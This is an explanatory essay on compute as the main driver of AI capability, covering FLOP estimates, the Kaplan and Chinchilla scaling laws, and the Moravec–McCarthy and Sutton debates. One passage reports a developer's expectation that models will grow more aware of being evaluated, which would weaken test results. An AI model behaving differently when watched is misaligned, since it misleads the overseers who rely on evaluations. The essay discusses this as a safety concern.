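# Compute as the main driver of AI capability, and whether intelligent models can be built without understanding their internals

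## What does it mean to say that compute drives AI capability?

Modern AI systems such as ChatGPT are neural networks: large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers choose the general form of the function, gather a great deal of data, and have a computer adjust the numbers until the outputs are good. They do not write the rules the system uses to answer a question. Many people in the field claim that compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train or run a model, determines how capable the model is more than anything else does. They also claim that people can build an intelligent system this way without understanding how it works inside. Each claim has weaker and stronger versions, and it is easy to take evidence for a weak version as evidence for a strong one.

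### Networks, training and use

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and passes on the result after a small non-linear adjustment. The weights make up nearly all of the network's parameters. Before training, they have random values, so the output is noise.

A language model is a network that works on text, which is first split into tokens (often a word or part of one). Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first and broadest phase, the training program feeds in passages from a large body of text, compares the model's probabilities with the tokens that do come next, and computes the loss, the number that training reduces. For language models, the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model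 gave to the right token, averaged over many tokens. The loss is 0 if the model always gives the right token a probability of 1, and 0.69 if it always gives it a probability of one half. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, puts the loss of GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, at about 0.99 on a sample of the company's own code. If the logarithm is the natural one, that means a typical probability of 37% for the right token.

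The program then works backwards through the network to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. It moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, which completes one step, and goes on to the next batch of text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained most of their models for 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each.

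Further training usually follows. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, such as maths problems, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. In Pachocki's simplified picture, a developer builds a large computer, pretrains a model on it, and then uses RL and other techniques to draw out the model's latent abilities.

Inference is the use of the trained model. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and every token takes a full pass through the network, so a longer answer takes more compute. Many current models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before the final answer, so developers can use extra compute at this stage too. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a recent textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes a shift of emphasis in the field from learning during training to learning at inference time.

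### Counting the arithmetic

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measures the size of a job, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, two short formulas are enough for most purposes. In both, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

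Running a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token, because nearly all of the computation is multiplying by weights. For each token, each weight multiplies one incoming number and the product is added to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues counted this way in 2020, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still treats it as the standard method.

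Training costs about three times as much per token, which gives a total of

C ≈ 6ND.

The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, accounts for 2 of the 6 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass accounts for the other 4 because it makes two calculations in each layer. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth-observation data, describes both for a single layer. One finds how the loss depends on the layer's inputs, which the previous layer needs for its own calculation. The other finds how the loss depends on the layer's weights, which is needed to update them. Each requires a multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass, at 2 FLOP per parameter. Using the model without training it requires no backward pass, so the compute falls to 2N.

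Chinchilla makes a convenient example. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave this model 70 billion parameters and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens:

- training: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP
- use: 2 × (7 × 10^10) = 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, puts the peak speed of an Nvidia H800 chip at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second and assumes that pretraining reaches 15 to 35% of that peak. At those speeds, a single H800 would need between 54 and 126 years to train Chinchilla, and a thousand of them would need roughly three to seven weeks. Dividing the training compute, 6ND, by the compute needed to process each token in use, 2N, gives 3D, so Chinchilla would have to process 4.2 trillion tokens for its users before running it had used as much compute as training it.

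Both formulas are approximations that leave out attention, the part of the network in which each token draws on earlier ones. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer. In the formula that Kaplan and colleagues give, the ratio of this extra compute to 2N is the length of the text in tokens divided by twelve times the network's width (the count of numbers it carries for each token). In a network 8,192 wide, a text of 2,000 tokens adds about 2%, while a text of 100,000 tokens roughly doubles the compute. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, ignores attention because it typically took less than 10% of the total compute in the models under study. In models that are not dense, each token passes through only part of the network, so N has to mean the parameters in that part.

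Even for dense models, the 6ND estimate can be somewhat off. For Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, 6ND comes to 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP, an eighth below the 5.76 × 10^23 that Hoffmann and colleagues state. An error of this size hardly matters when comparing budgets that differ by factors of ten or a thousand.

### Three claims of different strength

In its weakest sense, "compute drives capability" means that compute is necessary, so nobody gets a highly capable model without using a lot of it. A model that matched the best of its day with very little compute would refute this. How much counts as "a lot" changes as better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. A model trained with little compute on the outputs of one that used far more is a doubtful counterexample, because it indirectly relies on the other model's compute. Even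 if compute is necessary, it isn't sufficient, since a model trained to predict random characters would gain no useful ability even with 10^26 FLOP of training.

A stronger claim is that, with methods held fixed, performance is a predictable function of compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell along a smooth curve as compute grew, with some of their trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered; varying the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect. The trend holds as long as model size and data grow together; if one is held fixed while the other grows, the returns diminish. A recipe that worked at small scale and then stalled would be evidence against predictability, as would large runs whose losses repeatedly differed from the forecasts made from smaller ones.

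The claim that compute drives capability can also hold for loss without holding for specific abilities. Pachocki thinks loss is the measure to watch, yet he writes in the OpenAI essay that it was not at all clear beforehand which capabilities would appear at which loss.

The qualification "with methods held fixed" matters because compute alone does not determine performance. Chinchilla had the same compute budget as Gopher but clearly outperformed it, because Hoffmann and colleagues used it to train a smaller model on more data. Chinchilla also outperformed Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters and 270 billion training tokens, and so (by 6ND) took nearly 50% more compute. Performance can still be predicted from compute, since a different recipe may have a different curve.

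The strongest claim is that compute explains most of the progress in AI so far. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a regularly updated dashboard, describes the story of AI progress as "dominated by scale". *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), an essay on a well-known 2020 forecast of AI timelines, says more bluntly that improvement since 2020 "really has come from compute". Neither of the weaker claims establishes this, because compute, data and methods all improved over the same years, and a curve that researchers measure with one fixed method cannot show how much methods improved.

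If newer models regularly beat older ones trained with more compute, that would count against the historical claim. There is at least one such case. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI judges that it very likely used less training compute. Epoch credits new techniques in post-training (the training that follows pretraining). It also expected OpenAI to return to using more training compute for its next flagship model, so this may be a temporary exception to the trend. Properly estimating how much progress came from compute and how much from better methods requires many models and a way to express improvements in methods in units of compute.

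Two confusions are common in arguments about the historical claim. The first is between physical compute and "effective FLOP", a measure that multiplies physical compute by a factor for better methods. Effective FLOP already include improvements in method, so if they explain progress, that is not evidence that data centres do. The Bio Anchors essay makes both points within a few lines, and a reader could easily confuse them. The second confusion is between pretraining compute and compute in general. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's published losses barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that the company's progress came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. This is evidence against pretraining as the source of the gains, but RL and long chains of thought also use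 compute, so it settles little about compute as a whole.

### How fast training compute has grown

Training compute has grown rapidly, however much of AI's progress it accounts for. In its 5 November 2026 update, Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. At that rate it doubles every 5.2 months, and it has grown by a factor of about 10,000 over the whole period. Epoch AI's July 2026 summary gives an uncertainty range of four- to sixfold a year. It lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run at that time, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or roughly 850 times the compute used to train Chinchilla.

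Most of the growth in compute comes from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training is rising 3.5-fold a year, and that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen by 49% a year since 2023. Together these imply that compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, which is close to the estimated rate, although the periods do not quite match. Epoch AI also attributes the 4.4-fold annual growth in compute for AI models since 2010 mainly to higher spending.

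These are outsiders' estimates, and for closed models (those whose parameters the developer keeps private) they are based on little data, because developers publish few figures. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes pretraining metrics as data that laboratories usually guard as trade secrets, and the metrics OpenAI released in November 2026 were a series of losses, not FLOP counts. Epoch AI can estimate compute from the size of a model and its data if the developer discloses both. Otherwise, it sometimes has to infer compute from the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. It obtained its low-precision figure for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, this way. Such a figure can't be used as evidence that compute predicts benchmark scores, because it was derived from those scores.

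### Building a model and relying on it

Training a model doesn't require anyone to know what its parameters mean. Engineers write the code that computes the loss and adjusts the parameters. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameter values came from running such code, and nobody chose them individually. Pachocki calls pretraining a "less interpretable process" than the conventional design of software for particular purposes.

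Existing models show that people can build capable models without understanding their internals. Anyone who disagrees would have to argue that these models are not capable or that their makers do understand them.

Saying that people can rely on such models to behave as intended in situations nobody has tested is a further claim. Suppose a network sorts photographs of starfish from photographs of sea urchins and makes no mistakes on the test photographs. Training may have made it sensitive to the animals' outlines, or to a ringed texture that only the starfish had in this collection. The test score is the same in both cases, and the difference appears when the network is given a photograph of a sea urchin with rings. Someone who could read the parameters would know in advance which feature the network uses, while someone who sees only inputs and outputs has to think of trying a ringed sea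 urchin.

A model can be reliable even if nobody understands its internals. If it is used in conditions that closely resemble the tests and its mistakes do little harm, good test results may be enough. The problem is abilities that nobody has thought to test. Pachocki expects the next advances to bring capabilities that he cannot name and that OpenAI may not be testing for. He also expects models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated, which would make good test results less reliable.

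His view is useful because he builds these systems and does not think they are safe to scale without limit. On 6 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published his essay *An Alien Mind*. He wrote, as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to continue responsibly at full speed for much longer. (Alignment means getting a model to pursue what its developers intend.) This is one insider's judgement, not a measurement. In November he went further and proposed that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measures, and stay below them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a definite milestone. He assumes that developers will be able to build the next models before they can understand and monitor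 them well enough.

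## Who argued that computing power matters more than clever design, and who disagreed?

The claim that compute matters more than clever design goes back at least to Hans Moravec, who worked on computer vision at Stanford in the 1970s. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) blamed AI's disappointing progress on its computers, which he thought were about a million times too weak. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, replied within weeks, doubting the essay's conclusions.

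### A million times too slow

Moravec argued that intelligence can't be all that hard to build, because evolution produced it several times. Octopuses and squid became intelligent separately from vertebrates, since the last ancestor the two groups share was something like a hydra with a primitive net of nerves. Birds became intelligent separately from mammals, and they rely on parts of the brain that mammals don't have. Moravec also thought that size mattered, and estimated that a million neurons are enough for the fast but stereotyped behaviour of a bee, while vision with images takes a billion and anything near human intelligence takes a hundred billion.

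Moravec used vision to compare the brain with a computer. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated its signal as a picture of a million pixels. He judged the visual cortex thick enough for a thousand successive layers of neurons, each carrying out one simple operation, such as finding edges, on the whole picture. The eye handles about ten pictures a second, which makes 10,000 whole-picture operations per second. The PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories at the time, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec then reduced that figure by roughly a factor of ten, because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture.

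Moravec's other estimate covers the whole brain. It measures, in bits per second, how many different states a machine can reach in a given time. For 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not and able to change every millisecond, this comes to 4 × 10^13 bits per second, against at most 10^7 for the PDP-10. He put the difference at a factor of about a million. The comparison favours the brain because he cut only the computer's figure, by about two thirds, to allow for the many sequences of instructions that end in the same state. Many patterns of neurons firing may also be equivalent.

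Moravec expected the gap to close within ten years. A million dollars bought about a thousand small computers in 1976, and he thought it would buy the equivalent of a million of them by 1986. This was far too early. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he put the date in the 2020s, this time for cheap machines.

Moravec thought part of the value of compute was that it helps people find good methods. Engineers refined the theory of flight after they had some bad aeroplanes to learn from, and he thought AI researchers likewise needed machines fast enough to try out schemes that were still impractical. They could then use the results to improve their designs. This argument is more modest than the essay's most famous line, "With enough power anything will fly," which sounds like a claim that compute is sufficient.

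McCarthy was not persuaded. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that the ideas of the day were not guaranteed to produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times what Moravec asked for. He thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough. But he allowed that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase in processing power".

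Moravec had claimed that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the machines to run them. McCarthy called this "simply false", and his best argument used Moravec's own figures. By those figures, a PDP-10 could do everything the visual system does to one picture in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and a newer model would need only about nine hours. If anyone had known how to write a program that could see, they could have demonstrated it on a single picture.

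McCarthy's point is sound, but it concerns the computation needed to run an existing program. Finding that program can take far more. Training Chinchilla took as much arithmetic as running it on 4.2 trillion tokens, so someone willing to wait could run the finished model on a machine far too slow to have trained it.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the most effective methods in 70 years of AI research have been general ones that make use of computation. He attributes this to the falling cost of computing. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power will stay fixed, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But much more computing power becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, and methods that can use it then overtake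 those that can't. Sutton grants that researchers could pursue both approaches, but he says that in practice the two compete for researchers' time, and that built-in knowledge tends to make systems more complicated and harder to scale.

He gives four cases:

| Field | What researchers built in | What won | What the winner needed besides compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Human understanding of the game's structure | Massive, deep search, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 | Special hardware and software |
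| Go | Human knowledge and special features of the game, to avoid search | Search at scale, some 20 years later | A way to learn the value of positions from games the program played against itself |
| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical methods from the 1970s on, then deep learning | Huge training sets, in the case of deep learning |
| Vision | Edges, simple solid shapes and hand-designed image features | Deep neural networks | Convolution (one small filter for every part of the image) and some assumptions about what stays the same when an image changes |

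Samuel Albanie used to design vision networks by hand at Oxford. In early 2021, a simple system with far more pretraining compute beat his approach, and he spent the afternoon walking around a park in shock, according to a passage of his reproduced in New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything* (2026). The post itself argues that compute is necessary but not sufficient. McCarthy had agreed only that it was not sufficient, since he thought good enough programs could reach human-level intelligence on the computers of 1976.

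Sutton's essay recommends general methods that keep improving as compute grows, and he names two, search and learning. He doesn't claim that compute is sufficient, and people still have to invent the methods. Convolution, for example, builds in the human knowledge that a cat looks much the same in the left corner of an image as in the right. The useful question is therefore how much to build in, and Sutton argues for only the means by which a system can discover things for itself.

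Sutton chose his four cases in hindsight, and he doesn't count the general methods that used a great deal of compute and failed. Data and learning methods also improved in some of these fields while computers got faster. The cases are good evidence that methods which couldn't use more compute lost out, but weaker evidence that compute alone produced the gains.

Sutton's premise that computing keeps getting cheaper also explains less of the growth in training compute than it used to. Epoch AI's estimates imply that cheaper computing accounts for only about a quarter of the recent growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, and higher spending for the rest. In Sutton's argument, researchers only have to wait for computers to get cheaper, but growth at this pace will last only as long as companies keep raising their budgets.

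### The scaling hypothesis

The independent writer Gwern Branwen took the argument further in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Branwen argued that scaling up a simple learning method could lead to general intelligence. Intelligence, on this view, may consist of nothing more than simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a very large scale. Nobody would have to design a module for reasoning or planning, because a large enough network would learn to do these things.

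Branwen's main evidence was GPT-3. It was 117 times the size of GPT-2, and it could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token. Branwen had expected the returns from scale to start falling off at around 100 billion parameters, but they had not done so at GPT-3's 175 billion.

Branwen also suggests why this might happen. A network can memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need to encode a general method of addition, so memorising is easier on a small dataset. The internet contains too many sums to memorise, so with enough text and training, the general method becomes the simplest way to predict them all. This is a guess about questions that researchers were still debating. If he is right, compute helps only when the data are varied enough to make memorising a bad strategy.

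One of his own comparisons supports this. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP), only about twice an estimate for AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. Yet GPT-3 could translate, unscramble anagrams and write simple code. The obvious explanation for its greater breadth is that it learned from text on almost every subject, while AlphaGo Zero learned from games of Go. A factor of two in compute can hardly account for the difference.

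Breadth of data was already on a list that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, drew up in 2017 in a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In Patel's *Dario Amodei*, an interview from February 2026 with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled the seven things that he thought mattered:

1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality and breadth of the data
4. the length of training
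5. an objective that can go on scaling, such as predicting the next token or earning a reward for reaching a goal
6. and 7. normalisation and conditioning, which keep the calculations numerically stable

Only the first and fourth items are plainly about compute. The quantity of data is partly about compute, because every extra training token requires more arithmetic (the D in C ≈ 6ND). The others are conditions that must be met for compute to help. Researchers needed clever techniques to find objectives that scale and to keep very large networks stable, although Amodei says such techniques don't matter very much. His hypothesis is better read as a claim that a short list of things matters, with compute at the top.

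Amodei's example of breadth is the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. GPT-1 learned from roughly a billion words of mostly literary text and didn't generalise well to other kinds of writing. He says generalisation came when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a broad sample of the web. GPT-2 was also a much larger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. He now thinks RL is following the same course as pretraining.

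People often describe a model's size by its number of parameters, but none of these arguments makes that number a good measure of capability. In an August 2026 post quoted in Latent Space's *Death of Params*, Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, wrote that the parameter count is meaningful only alongside the amount of data, how the developer uses its compute, and the conditions in which people will run the model. He argued that parameters store knowledge, but that finding a software flaw may take twenty or more steps of inference, and that extra parameters don't help with this beyond a certain size.

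A blunter version of the argument, that FLOPs rather than parameters decide intelligence, appears in TMTPost's *从数参数到算算力* ("From counting parameters to counting compute"), a Chinese article about Tang's post. The article carries a notice saying AI generated its content, so the wording may not be Tang's. His own example doesn't establish this stronger claim. GLM-5.3 has the same base model and number of parameters as GLM-5.2, and it improved after about another month of RL, so extra parameters can't have caused the improvement. But Z.ai also trained the model on a much broader range of tasks, so the example can't separate the effect of more compute from that of the broader training.

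### Brains as a yardstick

Moravec compared the speed of brains with the speed of computers. A later approach compares the total computation each performs while it learns, which is the number of operations per second multiplied by the length of training. For a network, this is simply its training compute. One such ranking from 2022 runs as follows:

| Brain or model | Operations during learning |
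| --- | --- |
| Roundworm | 10^11 |
| Honey bee | 10^17 |
| Lizard | 10^19 |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 6 × 10^23 |
| Human | 10^25 |

Ranking the animals by training compute gives the order most people would expect. This is some evidence for the measure, but counting neurons would give much the same order, so the result doesn't show that training compute is the right measure.

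Large animals are harder to fit into the theory. Moravec's *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978) includes a chart that puts the sperm whale above humans in processing power. Moravec accepted the implication that people were perhaps not the most intelligent animals individually. McCarthy thought they probably were. Defenders of total training compute can reply that some whales mature faster than people do, and so get less training. They can also reply that the open ocean offers less to learn from, but that explanation relies on the quality of the data, which total training compute doesn't measure.

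The human figure of 10^25 operations is also very uncertain. It implies 10^16 operations per second if a person learns for thirty years, or about 10^9 seconds. Albanie gives Moravec's 1998 estimate as 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), which is 10^14 per second. Over the same thirty years, that rate gives 10^23 operations, which puts the human below GPT-3, a 2020 language model. So the ranking depends on what counts as an operation in a brain.

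Taken at face value, the table would also put Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times above a human adult. Yet in February 2026 even Amodei, who expects very rapid progress, still described "a country of geniuses in a data center" as something in the future. A defender of the theory could answer that it applies only to efficient learners, and that current networks learn less efficiently than brains. The theory needs that restriction, because the computers that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum performed about 5 × 10^28 operations and learned nothing. But unless someone measures efficiency separately, defenders can dismiss any system that does badly for its compute as inefficient, and the theory can't be proved wrong.

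### Learning from people or from experience

Supporters of large language models often cite Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, but Sutton is not so sure that it supports them. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, he said that language models clearly use massive computation but are also a way of building in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another case in which an approach built on human knowledge lost.

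Sutton objects to what language models learn from. An animal does something, sees what happens, and adjusts, whereas a language model in pretraining learns what a person wrote in a given situation. Sutton concludes that the model can predict what people would say but not what will happen, and that it doesn't adjust when something unexpected happens. He also argues that predicting the next token isn't a real goal, because it doesn't change anything in the world.

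Patel suggested that imitation could be a starting point for RL, because a model that has learned from people already gets some answers right. RL can build on those answers, as it did for models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a system can compute mathematical consequences but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world. He agreed that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge, but said that in practice this had always turned out badly. He was extrapolating from the same kind of history as in his essay, and language models might be an exception.

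More recently Sutton has given them some credit, putting them at roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has also co-founded Oak Lab, a company to build agents that learn continuously, so he now has a commercial stake in the question, as Amodei does.

A related objection is that language models learn from far more language than people do. Z.ai pretrained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. Someone who listened to speech at 150 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would hear about a billion words in twenty years. Even allowing for tokens that are shorter than words, GLM-5 saw about 20,000 times as much language. People also learn from sight, touch and action, which are not counted here, but a gap this large suggests that people learn differently from the model.

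Patel put a version of this to Amodei in their 2026 interview. If models could learn as people do, he asked, why would developers have to build special training environments to teach them to use Excel or a web browser? Amodei replied that developers want to give the model enough variety to generalise to tasks it hasn't seen, as happened with text, rather than teach it each skill separately.

Amodei accepted that the difference in data is a real puzzle, but guessed that it doesn't matter. A language model starts from random parameters, while a human brain starts with a structure shaped by evolution, so he compared pretraining to something between evolution and a person's own learning. Once trained, a model can also learn from its context, meaning the text in front of it, and Amodei said that models adapt very well within a context of a million tokens.

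The comparison with evolution makes the data gap less surprising, but it may support Sutton more than Amodei. Whatever evolution passes on has to fit in the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte. That is far too little for the equivalent of trillions of tokens of knowledge, but it could be enough for a good way of learning, which Sutton says language models lack. Learning in context is also limited because it leaves the parameters unchanged, so what a model learns from a long document in one conversation is gone in the next unless someone supplies it again.

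If Amodei is right, the need for extra data is mostly a one-time problem, because a developer can train a model once and then run any number of copies. Sutton sees the problem as coming after training, in jobs where the important facts aren't written down and a person would learn them over months of work. A model that kept improving for months in such a job, without its developer retraining it, would be strong evidence against him.

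## How does more training compute lower a model's error?

Developers who can afford only one very large training run can't find the best model size by trial and error, so they experiment on small models first. They train dozens or hundreds of them with different numbers of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), and measure each model's loss on text it didn't see in training. Then they fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results and extrapolate it to the size they want to build.

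Most scaling laws are power laws. If loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, for example, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 0.89, whatever the starting point. A power law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, which makes it easy to extend. Many versions add a floor that the loss can't go below, so only the excess loss, the part above the floor, shrinks by a constant factor.

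A model's loss also depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) defines the loss for a given N and D as the lowest that any choice of settings achieves. In practice, researchers can try only a limited number of settings, and if they tune the small models better than the large ones, the curve comes out too flat.

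Extending the curve is riskier than fitting it because small errors in the exponent matter more as compute grows. An error of 0.01 changes the predicted excess loss by about 2% at ten times the compute and by 7% at a thousand times. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, suggest keeping some pilot runs out of the fit and checking whether the curve predicts them. They also point out that a power law holds only in a middle range. With very little data, a model can do no better than a best guess, and near the floor, its error can barely fall further.

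Forecasts can still succeed across large differences in compute. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

### Two laws that disagreed

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a separate law for each resource. Loss fell as N^(−0.076) with model size N when data was plentiful, as D^(−0.095) with dataset size D when the model was large enough, and as C^(−0.050) with compute C when they used it as efficiently as possible. They concluded that most extra compute should go into a larger model. By their figures, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much data. OpenAI's GPT-3, from the same year, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two tokens per parameter.

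Hoffmann and colleagues reached a different answer in 2022, after training more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best split in three ways:

1. They followed the loss of models of various sizes as training went on, and noted which size was ahead at each amount of compute.
2. They fixed the compute at nine levels and varied the size of the model. Loss plotted against size makes a U shape, and the bottom of the U is the best size for that budget.
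3. They fitted one formula for the loss to all the runs.

The first two methods indicated that model size and training data should grow at almost the same rate, so with ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large. Hoffmann and colleagues accordingly trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter.

They blamed the disagreement on the learning rate. Training programs usually lower it gradually over a run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for runs of different lengths. But *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the 2020 result and found that the schedule was not the main cause. It identified three others: the 2020 paper had left out the compute used by the network's last layer, the initial warm-up period was too long for small models, and the training settings needed adjusting to the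 size of the model.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the gap to the 2020 paper's parameter count, which left out the embeddings, a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Barkeshli and colleagues also reproduced the gap by including or excluding this table.

The table matters because it makes up a large share of a small model and almost none of a large one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a network 512 numbers wide with 6 layers has about 26 million parameters in the table and 19 million elsewhere. A network 8,192 wide with 64 layers has 0.4 billion in the table and 52 billion elsewhere. The second network is about 2,700 times the size of the first without the table, but only about 1,200 times with it. Leaving out the table therefore makes model size appear to grow faster than it does, and most of the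 models in the 2020 paper were small enough for this to matter.

### The Chinchilla formula

The formula from the third method is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

and Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because earlier text doesn't fully determine what comes next. After "Dear", a letter could continue with any of thousands of names. A loss of 1.69 corresponds to a typical probability of 18% for the right token. E depends on the kind of text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, so losses on different test sets aren't comparable.

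The second term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from limited model size, and it shrinks as the model grows. The third, B/D^β, is the extra loss from limited data. Because the terms are added together, more of one resource can't remove the loss caused by a shortage of the other. For example, Zhao and Ren show that in Pythia, a family of open models, the small models levelled off as training continued, while the one with 12 billion parameters kept improving.

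For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

For Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, it gives

1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99.

The two models were trained with about the same amount of compute. Compared with the other model, Gopher's larger size lowered its error by 0.03, but its smaller training dataset raised it by 0.09.

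### Splitting a fixed budget

The same formula gives the best split. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so a developer with C FLOP to spend has to keep N × D equal to C/6. Making the model 1% larger then means using about 1% less data. The model term falls by α% of its value, and the data term rises by β% of its value. Enlarging the model is worthwhile as long as the fall is bigger than the rise, so at the best split the two are equal:

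αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

Putting D = C/(6N) into this equation and solving for N gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The best D is C/6 divided by this N, so it grows as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β were equal, both exponents would be one half, and model size and data would grow at the same rate. With the published constants, the exponents are 0.45 for model size and 0.55 for data.

For Chinchilla's compute budget, these constants give a best model size of about 32 billion parameters, trained on 3 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues reported 40 billion parameters for nearly the same budget, using unrounded constants. Both figures are well below the 70 billion they chose for Chinchilla.

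Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* that the fit was at fault. They reconstructed the data from the plots in the 2022 paper and showed that the published formula fitted them badly. They also found the stated margins of error implausibly narrow, because margins that small would have required more than 600,000 training runs and Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500. The refit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

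With the refitted constants, the best model for Chinchilla's budget has about 73 billion parameters and is trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, which almost exactly matches the model Hoffmann and colleagues built. The three methods now agree, so the advice to increase model size and training data together has much stronger support than the original formula gave it.

A developer doesn't need to find the exact best split between model size and training data. With the original constants, moving from Chinchilla's actual split to the supposed optimum more than halves the model's size but lowers the loss by less than 0.01. A developer that expects heavy use therefore has good reason to train a smaller model on more data, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

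### What ten times the compute buys

The table starts from Chinchilla and multiplies the compute by ten at each step, splitting the increase evenly between model and data.

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, original constants | Loss, refitted constants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |
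| 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.78 | 1.86 |

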